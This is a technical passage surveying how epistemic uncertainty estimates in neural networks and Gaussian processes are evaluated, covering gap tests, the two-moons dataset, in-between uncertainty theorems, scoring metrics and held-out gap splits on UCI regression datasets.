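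Researchers therefore often measure distance between features, the internal representations that a network computes from its inputs. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) describes two common versions. One fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and measures the distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of the features. The other averages the distances to the k nearest inputs in a validation set. The paper relates epistemic uncertainty to how unusual an input is. For example, a network that has learned only cows and camels should have high epistemic uncertainty about a screwdriver.

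Distance in feature space can be small even when an object is new, because a classifier tends to discard information that it does not need to separate its classes, including information that might reveal an unfamiliar input. This is called feature collapse. For example, a network that distinguishes camels from cows by the sand in the background may give a screwdriver lying on sand almost the same features as a camel.

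To prevent it, Liu and colleagues place a Gaussian process on top of the features and require the mapping h from inputs to features to preserve distances approximately:

L₁ d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x₁, x₂)

The lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper bound stops small, meaningless changes from having large effects. The Gaussian process is also needed because an ordinary output layer's confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary, which can be large far from all training data.

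The bounds can be very loose. Liu and colleagues consider networks made of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If each correction changes by at most α times the change in its input, then m blocks give L₁ = (1 − α)ᵐ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵐ. For ten blocks and α = 0.5, the bounds are about 0.001 and 58, so two pairs of inputs that are equally far apart could have feature distances that differ by a factor of about 59,000. With α = 0.1 the factor is only about 7, but each block can then transform its input less. Liu and colleagues warn that overly strict bounds push the network towards copying its input, which harms its predictions.

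Even a good feature distance does not measure error. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which the density of training data in feature space was not enough to tell whether a prediction was correct.

Some methods produce the near–far pattern by design. Heiss and colleagues add a second output to the network for epistemic uncertainty. Its training loss penalises high values at the training inputs and low values across the whole input space. A setting chosen by the developer limits how high the uncertainty can rise far from the training data. Comparing near and far inputs can show whether this training worked, but not whether the developer chose the right limit or the right distance.

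### Cases in which the pattern should not hold

Lorsung gives a counterexample based on a physics experiment in which the researchers know in advance that the true function has the form Cx³, and only the constant C is unknown. The data leave a gap in the middle of the input range, but a model should still have low uncertainty there. Wide uncertainty bands in the gap would be wrong because they would include functions that the researchers have already ruled out.

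The exact solution gives the same result. If C has prior variance 1 and there are observations at x = −2 and x = 2 with noise variance 0.01, the posterior variance of Cx³ is x⁶/12,801. This is 0.005 at the observations, 0.00008 at x = 1 and zero at x = 0, the middle of the gap.

If the true function is a cubic with unexpected bumps in the gap, the same low uncertainty is overconfident. The training data can be identical in both cases, so a plot of the model's uncertainty cannot show which case applies. An evaluator has to know which assumptions the modeller was justified in making. Lorsung treats rising uncertainty away from the data as a useful guideline with exceptions, and concludes that there is no task-independent ground truth for good uncertainty.

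The pattern can also fail close to the data if the function varies quickly. Suppose the true function is sin(4πx) and the observations at x = 0 and x = 0.5 both equal the true value, 0. The Gaussian process with length scale 1 predicts 0 everywhere, with a variance of only 0.007 at x = 0.125. The true value there is 1, so the squared error is more than 130 times the variance. With a length scale of 0.1, the variance there would be 0.79, and the same error would be unsurprising. A test based only on low uncertainty near the data would favour the first model.

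In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) show epistemic uncertainty at the peaks and troughs of a sine curve even where the data are fairly dense, and attribute it to the high curvature there. Curvature can cause such uncertainty directly in an ensemble, because the members may round off a peak in different ways. With a fixed kernel, the variance of a Gaussian process does not depend on the outcomes, so curvature can affect it only if the analyst adjusts the kernel, for example by fitting the length scale to the data.

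Epistemic uncertainty can also be high near training inputs because the labels are noisy. If the noise variance in the first example is 1 instead of 0.01, the epistemic variance at the observed input is 0.5, which is more than the 0.23 found half a unit away from the observation with the lower noise. Reducing the variance at the observed input to 0.01 takes 100 of the noisier observations there. Uncertainty at a training input is therefore low only if the labels there are precise or numerous. Heiss and colleagues avoid this problem by studying settings with negligible noise, and they extend their requirement only to cases with small noise.

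### The objection of Bickford Smith and colleagues

Kendall and Gal measured a model's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on test images similar to its training images and on images from unrelated datasets. Epistemic uncertainty was considerably higher on the unrelated images, while aleatoric uncertainty was roughly the same. They concluded that only epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs unlike the training data.

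*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* calls the implications of this conclusion misleading. The aleatoric and epistemic parts are both estimates based on the model's own beliefs, which may not match the process that generates the data. The entropy split does not require the aleatoric part to stay constant as inputs move away from the training data.

A Gaussian process classifier, for example, passes f(x) through the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−f)) to get the probability of class 1. Suppose one input has about 1,000 labels, 88 per cent of them from class 1. The posterior for f at this input then has a mean of about 2 and a variance of about 0.01. Far from the training data, f still has its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

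| Input | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the labelled input | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | less than 0.001 bits |
| Far from all labels | 1.00 bit | 0.86 bits | 0.14 bits |

Total entropy rises by 0.47 bits, and the aleatoric part accounts for more than two thirds of the increase. The aleatoric estimate at the distant input, 0.86 bits, is the average entropy over the many probabilities the prior allows there, and does not reflect randomness observed in that region. If the true probability at the distant input is 0.99, the actual entropy is only 0.08 bits, and most of the uncertainty due to lack of data has been counted as aleatoric.

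Bickford Smith and colleagues also argue that how much uncertainty is reducible depends on how people will collect new data. In the first Gaussian process example, the variance at x = 2 is 0.98. A thousand more observations at x = 0 would leave it at 0.98, but one observation at x = 2 would reduce it to about 0.01. Calling the uncertainty at x = 2 reducible therefore assumes that someone will take measurements near there. This dependence can disappear for a correctly specified Bayesian model with exact updating and data from across the input space, but these conditions are strict.

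Much of this is compatible with near–far tests, which only require the epistemic estimate to be higher far from the data than near it. Aleatoric uncertainty can change as well, and mutual information does rise in the classifier example. In regression with a known, constant noise variance, Kendall and Gal's claim about the aleatoric part is true by assumption, so any increase in the total variance must be epistemic.

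Defenders can also cite Bickford Smith and colleagues' own experiment on choosing which inputs to label. Choosing by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, although in the setups they studied, mutual information tended to be the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that mutual information is better at tracking what the next few labels will reveal about the model's parameters. An epistemic score can thus rank inputs usefully even if its values are inaccurate, which supports tests that check how a score ranks near inputs relative to far ones.

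## Tests on small synthetic datasets that can be plotted

When inputs have only one or two dimensions, an evaluator can plot the estimated epistemic uncertainty at every input and see where it is low or high. The most common plot shows a regression model trained on two clusters of points with a gap between them. If only nearby inputs have similar outcomes, the model should be uncertain both in the gap and beyond the outer edges of the data. Researchers call uncertainty in the gap "in-between uncertainty", and several popular methods fail to produce it.

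### The one-dimensional gap test

1. Choose a function and a noise level, such as a sine wave with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.
2. Draw the training inputs from two separate intervals, leaving a gap between them and empty space on both sides.
3. Train the model. If the method allows it, fix the noise at its true value, so that a poor noise estimate cannot distort the epistemic one.
4. Plot the mean prediction with a band of two standard deviations of f(x), leaving out the output noise.
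5. Make the same plot for a reference, either a Gaussian process or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network with the same prior.

A model passes if its band is narrow at both clusters, widens in the gap between them and keeps widening beyond the data. Models that fail typically have a band about as narrow in the gap as at the clusters, even where the mean prediction departs from the true curve. A band that is wide everywhere also fails, because the data have not reduced the model's uncertainty.

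Leaving out the noise makes the bulge much easier to see. Suppose the epistemic standard deviation is 0.02 at the data and 0.10 in the gap, and the noise standard deviation is 0.10 throughout. The epistemic band is then five times as wide in the gap as at the data, but the total band is only 39 per cent wider.

A model can also pass a test based on plots of total uncertainty without estimating epistemic uncertainty at all. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) repeats a classic version of the test with 20 training points. Simple Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) had high predictive entropy outside the training range, which creates "the impression that BNNs are useful OOD [out-of-distribution] detectors". An ordinary network that predicts one Gaussian with input-dependent noise also had high entropy there.

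Some versions of the test have no gap. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) trains on y = x³ for inputs between −4 and 4 and checks that the band widens outside that range. This test is easier, since even Bayesian regression with a straight line passes it. A model's results can also differ between the gap and the edges. In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019), Ober and Rasmussen found, to their surprise, that a neural linear model did worse than a simpler alternative in the gap but better at the edges.

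### Mean-field inference on a noisy sine

In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) used the test to compare ways of approximating the same Bayesian network. Their data were two clusters of points from a sine wave with Gaussian noise. The network had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, and they fixed the model's noise at the true standard deviation of 0.1.

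With mean-field variational inference, the band was about as wide in the gap as at the data. Variational inference with a full covariance matrix, which allows the weights to be correlated, gave a wider band in the gap but was slightly underconfident at the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the linearised Laplace approximation gave narrow bands at the data and wider ones in the gap. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used the same network and prior, so the failure of mean-field inference came from the approximation, not the model.

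Linearised Laplace replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the trained weights. Its epistemic variance is g(x)ᵀΣg(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance of a Gaussian approximation to their posterior. One can instead sample weights from this Gaussian and run the original network with each sample. Foong and colleagues left this version out of the plot because its error bars filled the whole figure. With the activation function ReLU, which returns max(0, a) for an input a, the linearised version's error band is discontinuous because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero, which makes the gradient jump too.

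They estimated the bands for the other three methods from 100 samples of the network. If the sampled outputs are roughly normal, each estimated standard deviation has a random error of about 7 per cent, so the plots can show a large bulge but not small differences between methods.

### Why the variance cannot rise in the gap

The same paper proves that one kind of mean-field network can never pass. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, its input weights are fixed, and its output weights are random and independent. Unit i computes aᵢ = uᵢx + vᵢ, and the output is

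f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ φ(aᵢ) + b

where φ is the ReLU function. The variances of independent terms add up, so

Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] φ(aᵢ)² + Var[b]

As x varies, each φ(aᵢ)² is zero on one side of a point and a parabola on the other. This shape is convex, so a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below it. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, so if the variance is 0.01 at x = −1 and x = 1, it cannot exceed 0.01 between them.

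Correlated weights avoid this restriction. Take a network with two hidden units and output

f(x) = cφ(x + 1) − 2cφ(x)

where c is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The two output weights, c and −2c, are perfectly correlated. The table compares the resulting variance with that of a network whose weights have the same variances, 1 and 4, but are independent.

| Input | Variance with correlated weights | Variance with independent weights |
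|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

With correlated weights, every sampled function passes through zero at −1 and 1, and the functions differ in between. Making the weights independent leaves the variance at x = 0 unchanged but raises it to 8 at x = 1, where it should be small given the data. A mean-field method can reduce this error only by shrinking the variances of the weights, which also removes the bulge in variance between −1 and 1.

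The proof does not cover the network in the noisy-sine plot, which had tanh units and random input weights. Foong and colleagues therefore trained three ReLU networks on the same data. Mean-field inference gave a convex variance, whether applied to all the weights or only to the output weights. Uncertainty increased in the gap when the input weights were fixed and the output weights had a full covariance matrix. For ReLU networks, this suggests that treating the output weights as independent prevents the increase.

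### Theorems for one-layer and deeper networks

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks whose input weights are also random. Their first theorem covers any network with one hidden ReLU layer and independent Gaussian weights. For one-dimensional inputs p and q on opposite sides of zero, and any input r closer to zero than both, it states that

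Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the variance is 0.01 at −1 and 1, it can therefore be at most 0.02 between them. This limit is looser than the one convexity gives, but it still rules out a large bulge. With more input dimensions, the theorem applies along lines through the origin and along lines that cross, at right angles, a plane where one input is zero.

How much of the gap the theorem covers depends on where the gap is. With clusters at −1 and 3, the theorem limits the variance only between −1 and 1, and with clusters at 2 and 4 it sets no limit. An evaluator who wants the theorem to apply should therefore centre the gap on zero. Normalising the inputs does this if the clusters are equally large and equally spread out.

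A second theorem shows that Monte Carlo dropout on the same architecture has a convex variance if it never drops the inputs. Neither result depends on the prior or the optimiser. To demonstrate this, the researchers skipped Bayesian inference and trained networks of 50 units directly to match a variance curve with a bulge. Both methods gave too little variance near the origin and, farther out, too much.

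The restriction disappears with two or more hidden layers, because both methods can then approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous non-negative variance function h(x), by a third theorem. The proof for mean-field networks uses two units in the second hidden layer. The first has an almost fixed output weight and supplies the mean. The second computes √h(x) almost deterministically, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it contributes a variance of h(x).

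Such weights exist, but training may not find them. To test this, the researchers placed two clusters of data in a two-dimensional input space and measured uncertainty at 300 evenly spaced points on the line through both clusters from (−1.2, −1.2) to (1.2, 1.2). At each point, they divided the standard deviation of a Gaussian process by that of the network to get what they call the overconfidence ratio. The Gaussian process is the exact limit of the same Bayesian network as its layers become infinitely wide, so an accurate approximation should have a ratio close to 1.

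Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which was run only with one and two hidden layers, agreed closely with the Gaussian process. Mean-field inference and dropout often had ratios of about 10 between the clusters and somewhat below 1 at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. In another experiment, training started from weights that gave the right bulge, but the bulge still disappeared. Foong and colleagues conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible.

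Network width can also change the outcome. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) ran a one-dimensional test on networks with 5 and 100 hidden units, using a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. Of the variational methods compared, only the paper's own gave low and high uncertainty where desired at both sizes. Passing on a very small network is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass on a wider one.

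### What the reference can establish

A narrow band in the gap is not always a mistake, as the straight-line and cubic examples in the previous section showed. Foong and colleagues therefore needed the reference to show that the exact posterior of their neural network has in-between uncertainty, which the approximations lose.

However, the reference depends on the prior. A common choice gives every weight a normal prior with variance 1. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this gives the output at the origin a prior standard deviation of about 1,000, which is far too large for normalised data. Foong and colleagues instead divided the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the spread of the functions moderate.

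Exact inference with a reasonable-looking prior can still give low uncertainty far from the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) reports this for infinitely wide networks with common architectures. A companion paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), contrasts these networks with a Gaussian process that looks ideal in a gap plot, like the one in the previous section. Using that Gaussian process as the reference for a neural network with a different prior tests the network's assumptions as well as its inference.

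*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* does not rely on the expectation that epistemic uncertainty is low near the training data and high far from it, because a linear classifier, for example, cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, however far the input is from the training data. Instead, it computes the correlation between its estimate and the variance from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small synthetic problems. This test can show whether the approximation follows the posterior, but it cannot reveal a poor prior, which affects the estimate and the Monte Carlo variance equally.

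### Two moons

The usual two-dimensional test for classification is two moons, in which the training points form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. *Know Your Limits* (2020) gives a typical setup, with 500 training and 250 validation points from the scikit-learn library's generator and a noise level of 0.125. After training, the evaluator computes the epistemic estimate on a grid that extends well beyond the crescents and plots it as a colour map.

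In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), a model passes if its uncertainty is low on the crescents and high everywhere else, including between them. The paper's method measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre, and adds a training penalty that keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. The model passes with this penalty but has low uncertainty even far from the data without it.

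A deep ensemble fails on the same data. Its members all separate the classes with nearly the same diagonal line, so the colour map shows a strip of high uncertainty along this line and near-certainty everywhere else, even far from the data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports the same pattern and attributes it to the simplicity of the dataset, which leads all the members to generalise in the same way.

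Both papers plot the ensemble's predictive entropy, which is total uncertainty. The ensemble would also fail with mutual information, which can't exceed predictive entropy and so is close to zero wherever the entropy is.

*Know Your Limits* plots mutual information. It was lowest around the training data, but the region of low uncertainty continued as a tube into areas without data. An ensemble reduced the problem, and an anchored ensemble, which pulls each member towards its own random weights during training, almost removed it.

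### Turning the plot into a number

Judging plots by eye becomes impractical when there are dozens of models to compare. The overconfidence ratio is one numerical alternative, but it needs a trustworthy reference. Other scores compare the uncertainty estimate with the locations of the training inputs.

Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, uses the Epistemic Uncertainty Coefficient, which he credits to Simonides. It is the Pearson correlation, over a set of inputs, between the epistemic estimate and the negative logarithm of the training density. The density comes from a kernel density estimate, which averages small Gaussian bumps, one centred on each training input. The coefficient is 1 if the epistemic estimate rises exactly linearly with this measure of sparsity.

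Klein applied it to a dataset called Noisy Sine, whose outcomes are sin(x) + 0.05x plus noise. The dataset alternates between dense regions with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, regions with half as many points and a noise standard deviation of 0.25, and gaps with no points. He trained networks with 27 different activation functions, using a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets the step size and path length automatically. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units.

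A network with the activation function Tanhshrink, x − tanh(x), had the highest coefficient, 0.969, but its plot showed that it clearly underestimated the uncertainty in the gaps. A network with Sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, had a more realistic band but a coefficient of only 0.470.

Klein explains that the coefficient does not measure the size of the uncertainty. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave it unchanged. The coefficient also penalises estimates that level off, as those of a Gaussian process do far from the data. For example, we can evaluate the Gaussian process from the previous section, with a single observation at 0, at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the bump has a standard deviation of 1, the negative log density is x²/2 plus a constant. The standard deviation of the Gaussian process is 0.10 at x = 0, 0.80 at x = 1, 0.99 at x = 2 and about 1 at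 the remaining points, which gives a coefficient of 0.57. A model that reports a standard deviation of 0.01x² has a perfect coefficient of 1, although its uncertainty at x = 5 is only 0.25.

Klein also calculates the AUROC for separating inputs in the gaps from inputs in the regions with data. This is the probability that a random input from the gaps has a higher epistemic estimate than a random input from the regions with data. For two moons, where the boundary of the data is less clear, he labels inputs as outside the data if their estimated density is below a threshold. The table shows the results for five of the activation functions.

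| Activation function | Coefficient, Noisy Sine | AUROC, Noisy Sine | AUROC, two moons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.720 | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| ReLU | 0.352 | 0.983 | 0.855 |
| Tanh | 0.207 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Tanhshrink | 0.969 | 0.914 | 0.761 |
| Sigmoid | 0.470 | 0.982 | 0.476 |

AUROC ranks the Sigmoid network above the Tanhshrink network on Noisy Sine, which agrees with the plots. But it depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing them all by 100 would not change it. It also distinguishes poorly between good models, since 21 of the 27 networks scored above 0.97. Nor does it measure how well a network fits the data. The LogSoftmax network had a mean squared error of 1.20, compared with 0.003 for Tanhshrink, yet its AUROC of 0.921 was slightly higher than Tanhshrink's.

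The last two columns also show how much the result depends on the dataset. Sigmoid is almost perfect on Noisy Sine but slightly worse than chance on two moons. Klein used near-exact inference on both, so the failure on two moons comes from the model itself rather than from approximate inference.

A more recent score checks the direction in which uncertainty changes. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, use Sampled Distance-Awareness, which *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) also sets out. Unlike the definitions of distance awareness discussed earlier, it uses the distance to the nearest training point, or to the nearest knot, a training point that the model uses to join the pieces of its curves. For N random test inputs x with nearest knot τ*, the score is

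SDA = (1/N) Σ 1[∇u(x)ᵀ(x − τ*) ≥ 0]

where ∇u is the gradient of the uncertainty and 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. SDA is therefore the share of test inputs at which uncertainty does not fall as one moves directly away from the nearest knot.

The 2026 paper evaluates spline networks, which are built from piecewise polynomials and use an error bound as their uncertainty estimate. The bound treats each coordinate separately, so its interpolation part can be zero at points where the model has no data. For example, if the knots are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), it is zero at both knots but also at (−1, 2) and (1, 0). Ataei and colleagues correct this by raising the bound to at least a constant times the distance to the nearest knot, except very close to the knots.

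| Method | SDA, 2 dimensions | SDA, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two ensembles | 45% and 53% | 52% and 50% |
| Two spline networks, original bound | 84% and 87% | 96% and 96% |
| The same networks, corrected bound | 99.5% and 99.8% | 99.9% and 98.4% |

The original bound scored well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, although in two dimensions it had 20 false low points and only five real knots. The researchers acknowledge that averaging over uniformly drawn inputs can hide failures in small regions. The improvement is also unsurprising, because the correction adds the same distance that the score uses.

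The ensembles' low scores are harder to interpret. In the two-dimensional experiment, 1,000 training points covered the whole input square, but only five of them were knots. We should not expect an ensemble trained on all 1,000 points to be less certain away from these five. Its near-chance score may therefore mean only that distance to a knot was the wrong measure for testing its uncertainty.

SDA does not measure how large the uncertainty is either. A model with the same uncertainty everywhere has a gradient of zero, and it scores 100 per cent because the condition includes equality. Evaluators should therefore report SDA together with the uncertainty values in the gap and at the data.

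### How the plots can mislead

Rescaling uncertainty can make a tiny increase look like a large one. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compares methods on three clusters of 200 training points in two dimensions, and rescales each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1. A variance that rises from 0.010 to 0.011 can then produce the same colour map as one that rises from 0.01 to 1. Rescaling is reasonable for comparing shapes, but the reader also needs the original minimum and maximum.

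Another risk is adjusting the prior until the plot looks right. The Gaussian process from the previous section, with observations at −2 and 2 and a length scale of 1, had a variance of 0.96 at the midpoint. This variance falls to 0.10 with a length scale of 3 and to 0.02 with a length scale of 5. In all three cases the inference is exact and the variance at the observations is about 0.01, so the length scale alone determines whether the plot shows a large bulge or almost none.

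Neural networks have similar settings. *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (2021) gets the desired uncertainty map on the two-moons dataset from an ensemble of 11 networks by adding a reward for diversity. The paper notes that the coefficient on this reward controls the behaviour and has to be high. The map therefore shows that the method can produce the pattern, but not that a user would choose the right coefficient without a plot to check.

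Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, found the same sensitivity in neural linear models. With a strong penalty on large weights, the network learned features that allowed hardly any variation in the gap, so the band there was narrow. Without the penalty, one random start gave a wide band, but most others did not. The two models in their main plot had nearly the same test log-likelihood, so that score would not have helped to choose between them. A single plot may therefore show a lucky run. Fixing the settings in advance and plotting several random starts would guard against both problems.

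It is also unclear how far these results apply to larger problems. Deep ensembles fail on two moons, yet *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* acknowledges that they succeed on many large datasets. This may be because large networks trained on complex data can disagree in more ways. If so, it would be a mistake to reject ensembles because they fail on two moons.

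In high dimensions, new inputs are less likely to lie between training points. With 200 training inputs on a line, the centre of the distribution almost certainly lies between some of them. In 100 dimensions, 200 random points from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its centre have only a 50 per cent chance of surrounding that centre, meaning that some weighted average of the points equals it. Most new inputs are farther out and less likely to be surrounded. Foong and colleagues accept that their theorems may matter less directly for such data, but they found similar overconfidence between clusters in five dimensions. They treat the plots as simple sanity checks, and take a failure as a sign that the method may also differ from the exact posterior elsewhere.

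With many input variables, the evaluator also can't plot the data to see where uncertainty should be high. Lorsung explains that it is hard to set a standard for good uncertainty in such data and adopts a modest one, that uncertainty should be significantly higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. For real datasets with a held-out gap, this means comparing the average uncertainty of the points in the gap with that of the other points.

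## Tests that hold out a region of real data

Real datasets rarely contain a gap as clean as the ones in synthetic plots, so researchers create one by removing a region of the data before training. The usual random split into training and test sets does not create a gap, because it leaves training inputs all around the test inputs. Suppose 900 inputs lie at intervals of 0.01 along one variable and an evaluator picks a random tenth of them for testing. About 99 per cent of the test inputs then have a training input only 0.01 away. If the evaluator holds out the middle third instead, the average test input is 0.75 away from the nearest training input.

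A method can therefore do well on random splits and still fail away from the training data. Foong and colleagues point out that mean-field variational inference scores well on the usual regression benchmarks but poorly on tasks where a program needs good uncertainty estimates to choose a series of actions.

### The gap split

To test in-between uncertainty on real data, they devised the following procedure, called a gap split.

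1. Choose one input variable and sort the dataset by it.
2. Set aside the middle third of the data points as the test set.
3. Train on the outer two thirds, using a tenth of them as validation data for choosing settings such as the learning rate.
4. Score the model on the middle third.
5. Repeat for every input variable and average the scores.
6. Run the same method on ordinary random splits to check that it can fit the data at all.

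The validation data in step 3 come from the outer regions, so they give no warning of a failure in the gap.

Foong and colleagues applied the procedure to nine regression datasets from the standard University of California, Irvine (UCI) collection. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test point, in nats, for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Higher is better, and values can be positive because probability densities can exceed 1. The plain network has a single set of trained weights and a constant noise variance, so it has no epistemic uncertainty.

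| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −1.1 | −105 ± 62 | 5.5 | −260 ± 47 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.8 | −100 ± 59 | 5.8 | −385 ± 82 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | −1.8 | −9 ± 4 | 3.4 | 2.2 ± 0.1 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.8 | −14 ± 7 | 3.2 | 2.2 ± 0.1 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.8 | −6 ± 3 | 6.4 | −16 ± 4 |

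Mean-field inference is close to the best method on random splits, but on the gap splits it is about as bad as the plain network, and both are dozens or hundreds of nats worse than linearised Laplace. For these two methods, the standard errors on the energy dataset are more than half as large as the averages, which suggests that a few input variables cause most of the failure.

Foong and colleagues conclude that only linearised Laplace does well on random splits and avoids catastrophic results in the gaps. Its score on the naval dataset still falls by 22 nats. Sampled Laplace and full-covariance inference lose only about one nat there, but they score about three nats lower than linearised Laplace on the random splits. A model whose intervals are too wide everywhere would produce this pattern, so step 6 is necessary.

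The methods differed little on the other datasets. On power, protein and wine, the plain network was competitive with the Bayesian ones. On power, for example, it scored −2.85 on random splits and −2.89 in the gaps, while linearised Laplace scored −2.83 and −2.89.

### Neural linear models and the effect of tuning

*Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, by Ober and Rasmussen, used the same gap splits to compare several ways of training neural linear models. Again, scores on random splits were a poor guide to scores in the gaps. One version learned its features by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the possible last-layer weights, with a penalty on large weights in the earlier layers. With two hidden layers, it scored 8.58 on the random splits of the naval dataset, close to the best model's 8.61. In the gaps it scored about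 −12,300, the worst result in the study, though its standard error was about 7,500.

Versions that also put a prior on the noise variance scored between −1 and −6 in the naval gaps and about −4 in the energy gaps. Ober and Rasmussen found no catastrophic failure in any individual split.

Ober and Rasmussen's plain networks complicate the earlier comparison. With one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, they scored −12 ± 5 in the naval gaps and −4 ± 1 in the energy gaps, while Foong and colleagues reported −886 and −68 for the same architecture. Foong and colleagues tuned their networks over a small grid of settings, whereas Ober and Rasmussen searched continuous ranges for the learning rates, the weight penalty and the length of training.

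The better-tuned plain network, which does not model epistemic uncertainty, did about as well as linearised Laplace had done in the earlier study. A good log-likelihood in the gap is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

### What log-likelihood in the gap measures

For a normal prediction with mean μ, noise variance σ² and epistemic variance v, the log-likelihood of an outcome y is

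log p(y|x) = −½ log(2π(σ² + v)) − (y − μ)² / (2(σ² + v))

The two variances appear only as a sum, so the score measures total uncertainty and accuracy together. The last term explains the size of the failures. If the plain tanh network's noise estimate was about right on the random splits of naval and similar on the gap splits, a score of −260 means its typical error in the gaps was about 23 predicted standard deviations.

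The next table uses invented numbers. The true noise variance is 0.25, and all four models use this value. Each has an epistemic standard deviation of 0.1 near the training data.

| Invented model | Error of the mean in the gap | Epistemic standard deviation in the gap | Expected log-likelihood in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, narrow band | 0 | 0.1 | −0.73 |
| Accurate, wide band | 0 | 0.5 | −0.82 |
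| Inaccurate, narrow band | 2 | 0.1 | −8.42 |
| Inaccurate, wide band | 2 | 2.0 | −2.14 |

A wide band improves the score by 6.3 nats when the mean is wrong and worsens it by 0.1 nats when the mean is right. The best-scoring model's uncertainty does not respond to the missing data. Its mean may be accurate because it has learned the right function or because the function happens to be simple in the gap, and the score is the same in both cases. This probably also explains the results on the power, protein and wine datasets, where predictions stayed accurate in the gaps, so the test had little to detect.

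### The relative change of epistemic uncertainty

A more direct test leaves the outcomes out and compares the epistemic estimates themselves. Thakur and colleagues compute the average epistemic standard deviation over test inputs in the gap, U_gap, and over test inputs from the regions with training data, U_covered. The measure is

relative change = (U_gap − U_covered) / U_covered

In another invented example, a model has epistemic standard deviations of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 at three covered inputs and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 at three gap inputs. The averages are 0.10 and 0.50, so the relative change is +400 per cent. A positive value means that the average epistemic uncertainty is higher in the gap, as the test requires.

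The formula printed in the paper divides by U_gap, which would give 80 per cent here and could never exceed 100. But the paper's results go up to 416 per cent, and the underlying averages Lorsung lists match division by U_covered.

Thakur and colleagues made six gap splits from three UCI datasets. Unlike Foong and colleagues, they made gaps only in input variables that correlate strongly with the outcome, because a gap in a variable that is useless for prediction should not make a model more uncertain. They then divided the remaining data ten times into training, validation and covered test inputs.

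The paper's own method, LUNA, trains a neural linear model. It fits several output layers to the same features and rewards them for having different slopes, so that they extrapolate differently. It then discards these layers and fits a Bayesian last layer to the features. The table shows the average percentage change.

| Method | Yacht: Froude number | Concrete: cement | Concrete: superplasticizer | Boston: rooms | Boston: lower-status residents | Boston: pupils per teacher |
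|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 72 | 76 | 119 | −16 | −2 | 18 |
| Deep ensemble | 27 | 121 | 163 | −6 | 19 | 40 |
| Neural linear model | 24 | −6 | 5 | −7 | −6 | −4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −52 | 7 | 12 | −16 | −12 | −5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −10 | −18 | 11 | −14 | −32 | 20 |
| LUNA | 59 | 56 | 416 | −11 | 29 | 61 |

Only LUNA and the deep ensemble had increases of more than one standard deviation on five of the six splits. LUNA had an advantage because the researchers chose settings for most other methods by validation log-likelihood, but for LUNA they picked the run with the most diverse output layers from the top 10 per cent on that score. LUNA's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 198 percentage points on the superplasticizer split.

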